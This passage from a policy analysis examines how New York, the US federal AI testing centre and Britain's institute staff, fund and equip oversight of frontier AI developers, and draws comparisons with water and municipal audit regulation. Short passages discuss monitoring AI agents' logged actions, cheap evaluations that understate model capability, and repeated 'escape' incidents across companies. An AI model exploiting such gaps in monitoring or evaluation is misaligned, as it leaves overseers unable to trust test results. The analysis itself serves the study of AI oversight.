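New York started late but has set up two teams. The Office of Digital Innovation, Governance, Integrity and Trust (DIGIT), in the Department of Financial Services, runs the RAISE Act's registration and reporting system. *NYS' new AI oversight office gets first full-time hire, Gov. Hochul announces* (Spangler, 2026) reports that the office's first full-time employee, Marc Gilman, was head of compliance at an AI security company. Governor Kathy Hochul announced his appointment in September, a little over three months before the law takes effect. According to WRFA's *AI Developers Required To Register With NYS, Follow Strict Guidelines*,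 the department's existing technology and cybersecurity specialists help him, and more full-time staff were due to join in the following months.

Finance.ua's *Нью-Йорк посилює контроль за ШІ*, a Ukrainian news report, puts the cost of carrying out the Act at $10.4 million, covering both staff and computer systems. If the figure is right, one state will spend about as much on a single law as the federal government spends on its testing centre.

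Attorney General Letitia James announced the second team, the AI Safety, Standards, Enforcement and Transparency (ASSET) Unit, on 17 November 2026. Cristy Phillips, formerly a special counsel in the office's Economic Justice Division, will head the unit, which will lead enforcement of the RAISE Act, according to StateScoop's *New York attorney general creates unit to oversee AI safety and enforcement* (2026). Legal 500's *NYAG’s New ASSET Unit Signals Increasing AI-Related Enforcement Activity From States* (2026) describes it as apparently the first state enforcement team focused solely on AI.

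DIGIT can penalise certain failures to disclose information or pay fees, while the Attorney General can sue over missing reports and misleading statements about catastrophic risk (EconoTimes, *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act*, 2026). This split lets each team specialise, but it could fail if DIGIT doesn't recognise a suspicious report and so never passes it on.

ASSET will have many other duties, including enforcing rules on chatbots that talk to suicidal users, AI-generated intimate images and performers in advertisements, and the security of personal data, according to Crowell & Moring's *New York Attorney General Establishes First-of-its-Kind AI Enforcement Unit* (2026). The Attorney General's office expects the unit to give technical help to other investigators, yet in November the office was advertising for lawyers. A lawyer can notice that a report is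 missing, but someone who has trained or tested models would be better at spotting a misleading one.

New York does have cheap ways to learn more. The RAISE Act lets members of the public report suspected critical safety incidents to DIGIT, and in September the Attorney General's office urged workers at AI companies to use its whistleblower portal. Tips help a small team decide where to look, but the team still needs someone who can judge whether a tip is serious.

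Other states have fewer specialists to call on. StateScoop reports that in a survey of state technology officials, 56 per cent said they had no dedicated AI budget and 75 per cent called insufficient staffing a major challenge. The survey mainly covered how states manage AI in their own offices, so it is only indirect evidence of how well they could oversee a developer.

### Pay, computing power and access

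The top standard salary for a US federal specialist in Washington is about $195,000. The think tank IFP used this figure to estimate that each specialist at the federal centre would cost about $350,000, including benefits and overheads. At that price, $10 million would pay for 28 people and leave almost nothing for computing. Most job offers at Britain's institute are between £65,000 and £145,000, plus a generous pension.

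Developers pay far more than regulators do. The Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI's employees received an average of about $1.5 million in shares in 2025. Some people will accept lower pay to do public work, particularly early in their careers or after making money in industry. But a regulator that relies on such people will probably lose many of them just as they become most useful. FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers* reports that Michael Kratsios, the White House's science adviser, acknowledged the problem at a House hearing in July 2026 and wanted CAISI to be able to recruit talented people for temporary "tours of duty".

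IFP estimated that the centre had about $15 million available in the 2026 financial year, counting half of a two-year loan from another government fund. It thought the centre needed at least $26 million a year to do a limited job and $84 million to do everything the administration had asked. IFP was arguing for more money, and it based its estimate partly on conversations with organisations that evaluate AI. Still, Representative Jay Obernolte, whose bill would give the centre $20 million a year, said it really needed closer to $100 million.

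Even IFP's larger budget includes little money for computing. It sets computing at 8 per cent of the cost of staff and overheads, or less than $6 million a year. That is less than 0.2 per cent of the roughly $3.3 billion a year that a company would have to spend on AI development to count as a very large developer under the FRONTIER Act.

A regulator doesn't need to match the cost of training a model, because testing is much cheaper. But running 23,000 trials at $10 each to look for a rare failure would take 2.3 per cent of the federal centre's annual budget, for one question about one model. Britain's institute has warned that cheaper tests can make a model seem less capable than it is, and that "the most informative evaluations may be expensive", according to MLex's *AI cyber risks may be understated by lower-budget tests, UK institute warns* (2026). An underfunded tester could therefore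 stop before the model succeeds and report that the model can't do the task, which is a version of the under-monitoring trap.

British researchers can use Isambard-AI, a public supercomputer in Bristol with about 5,400 advanced AI chips, but they share it with many other scientists. In 2025, xAI's Colossus data centre alone had about 200,000 such chips.

Access to the models is harder to buy. The EU can demand it, while the British and American testing bodies depend on agreements with developers. SB 53 and the RAISE Act require developers to send reports but don't give the states a general right to test models. Access can also vary between agencies of the same government. According to IFP, the US agency that defends critical infrastructure from cyberattacks still couldn't use Claude Mythos, a model with powerful hacking abilities, weeks after Anthropic released it.

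### When the regulator knows less

A national water authority usually knows more about water treatment than a small town does. If the town says that a high lead reading came from a dirty bottle, the auditor knows how to check.

With frontier AI, the developer usually has more expertise than the regulator. Suppose a developer's new model scores much higher than the last one on a biology test, and the company says this is only because it changed the format of the questions. A regulator with its own specialists could check by running both models in both formats, but one without them would have to accept the explanation or pay someone else to check it. That check may not be very independent if the only people available have worked for the company or hope to.

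This makes it easier for a developer to influence how the regulator understands the rules. When OpenAI and its critics disagreed about what "long-range autonomy" meant in its framework, the company's own experts knew the most about whether the model had it. A regulator that learned the subject from those experts might adopt their view without being pressured.

Officials who know too little can also be too strict. Hyperdimensional's *What Should Be Done*, a June 2026 essay by a former White House AI adviser, claimed that the administration was restricting new models without knowing what safety standard it would accept. The adviser now works for OpenAI, which has an interest in fewer restrictions, but the argument is plausible. An official who can't judge whether a model is safe may find it less risky for their career to block every release, or to approve every one.

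The reversal has exceptions. New York City has far more water engineers than some state drinking-water programmes, and Britain's institute may know more about testing for dangerous capabilities than a new AI company. Governments' weapons laboratories also have secret information, unavailable to even the largest developers, about which steps in making a biological weapon are hardest, so governments can write better tests for that risk. IFP expects the federal centre to develop such tests with the departments of Energy and Homeland Security.

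A government can also compare companies. Each developer knows its own unreleased models well but sees little of its competitors', whereas Britain's institute has examined models from several developers. A regulator that receives every company's incident reports might notice that three of them have had the same kind of escape, even though each company thinks its own was a fluke.

Checking procedural compliance usually takes less technical knowledge, so a small regulator might do well to start there and reserve its few specialists for claims that only they can check.

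### Paying for oversight

The simplest remedy for a shortage of money is to charge the companies. New York requires large developers to pay assessments that fund its oversight, much as banks and insurers already pay for the Department of Financial Services to supervise them. If ten developers split the reported $10.4 million equally, each would pay about $1 million, or 0.2 per cent of revenue for a company at the $500 million threshold.

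Fees work less well for towns. South Africa's Auditor-General charges municipalities for their audits, and those in financial trouble often pay late. The law protects the poorest by letting the national treasury cover any part of a struggling municipality's fee above 1 per cent of its spending. Struggling municipalities most need an audit, and without an arrangement like this they would be the least able to pay for one.

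Fees can make a regulator depend on the companies it regulates, particularly if there are few of them. Industry fees provide nearly half the budget of the US Food and Drug Administration, and every five years the agency negotiates with drug companies over what the money should pay for, such as faster reviews. A legislature could avoid much of this dependence by setting AI companies' fees with a fixed formula and letting the regulator decide how to spend the money.

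IFP also supports a foundation that could accept money from industry and charities for the federal centre's training schemes and partnerships. Such donations would be more flexible than a government budget, but also a greater threat to the centre's independence. A company could stop donating after a bad test result, whereas it must pay a regulator's compulsory fee whatever the regulator finds.

More funding won't necessarily attract specialists if civil service rules limit what they can earn. IFP notes that the federal government has special pay scales for some senior scientists, which the centre could use. Other governments may need similar exceptions.

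Sharing a laboratory helps when each body needs specialists or equipment only some of the time. Ten small towns could jointly pay for one chemist and one van to collect samples. New York is trying something similar for AI with a new centre at Binghamton University, which will evaluate advanced systems and help DIGIT review developers' frameworks. The centre has $55 million in donations and capital, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act*. The state could gain researchers it would struggle to hire as civil servants. But universities seek grants and computing power from AI companies, so the centre should publish where its money comes from.

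Besides sharing laboratories, states could share information. In *New York Could Share Frontier AI Safety Reports Nationwide Without New Legislation*, Narayan (2026) proposes that New York send confidential safety reports to other states through a platform that financial regulators already use. A state with no AI specialists could then rely on New York's reading of a report. This would be cheap, but any mistake New York made would spread to every state that relied on its reading, and one security breach could expose every company's reports.

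Automatic monitoring reduces the work of taking measurements, and China's air monitors made it harder for local officials to alter the results. But the equipment needs people to maintain it. In 2020, EPA inspectors in Jackson, Mississippi, found that the city had too few qualified operators and had not kept its automatic monitoring equipment calibrated. A poor town may therefore be better off with a simple test its staff can do reliably than with a sensor nobody can repair.

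A developer could automatically record every action its agents take, but a regulator with five employees couldn't read them all. It would probably need AI to search the records, and the best tools for this might come from the companies it was overseeing. The regulator could reduce the risk of relying on those companies by using models from at least two competing developers and having people check a random sample of the results.

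Private auditors can ease a shortage of specialists, but they bring the conflicts of interest seen in Gujarat. Governments also still need enough expertise to understand the auditors' reports.

Borrowing staff is the quickest way to fill a gap in skills. South Africa's Municipal Infrastructure Support Agent, a national agency, sends engineers to struggling municipalities. But an engineer may repair the treatment works and leave after two years without anyone else knowing how to run it. A sensible agreement would require the municipality to employ a junior engineer who learns the job before the borrowed engineer leaves.

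The people with the most useful experience for AI regulators often come from the developers and may want to go back. A specialist who hopes to return to OpenAI soon should not be judging its models. IFP suggests that regulators can also borrow people from universities, non-profit organisations and other parts of government as a stopgap, though few of them will have worked on a model as advanced as the ones they have to assess.

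Excluding everyone who has worked in industry would leave a regulator with very few experts. It could instead keep new recruits away from cases involving their former employers and make them wait a year before going back. In April 2026 the Trump administration hired someone who had worked at OpenAI and Anthropic to run the federal centre, and fired him within days. His replacement resigned after a few months.
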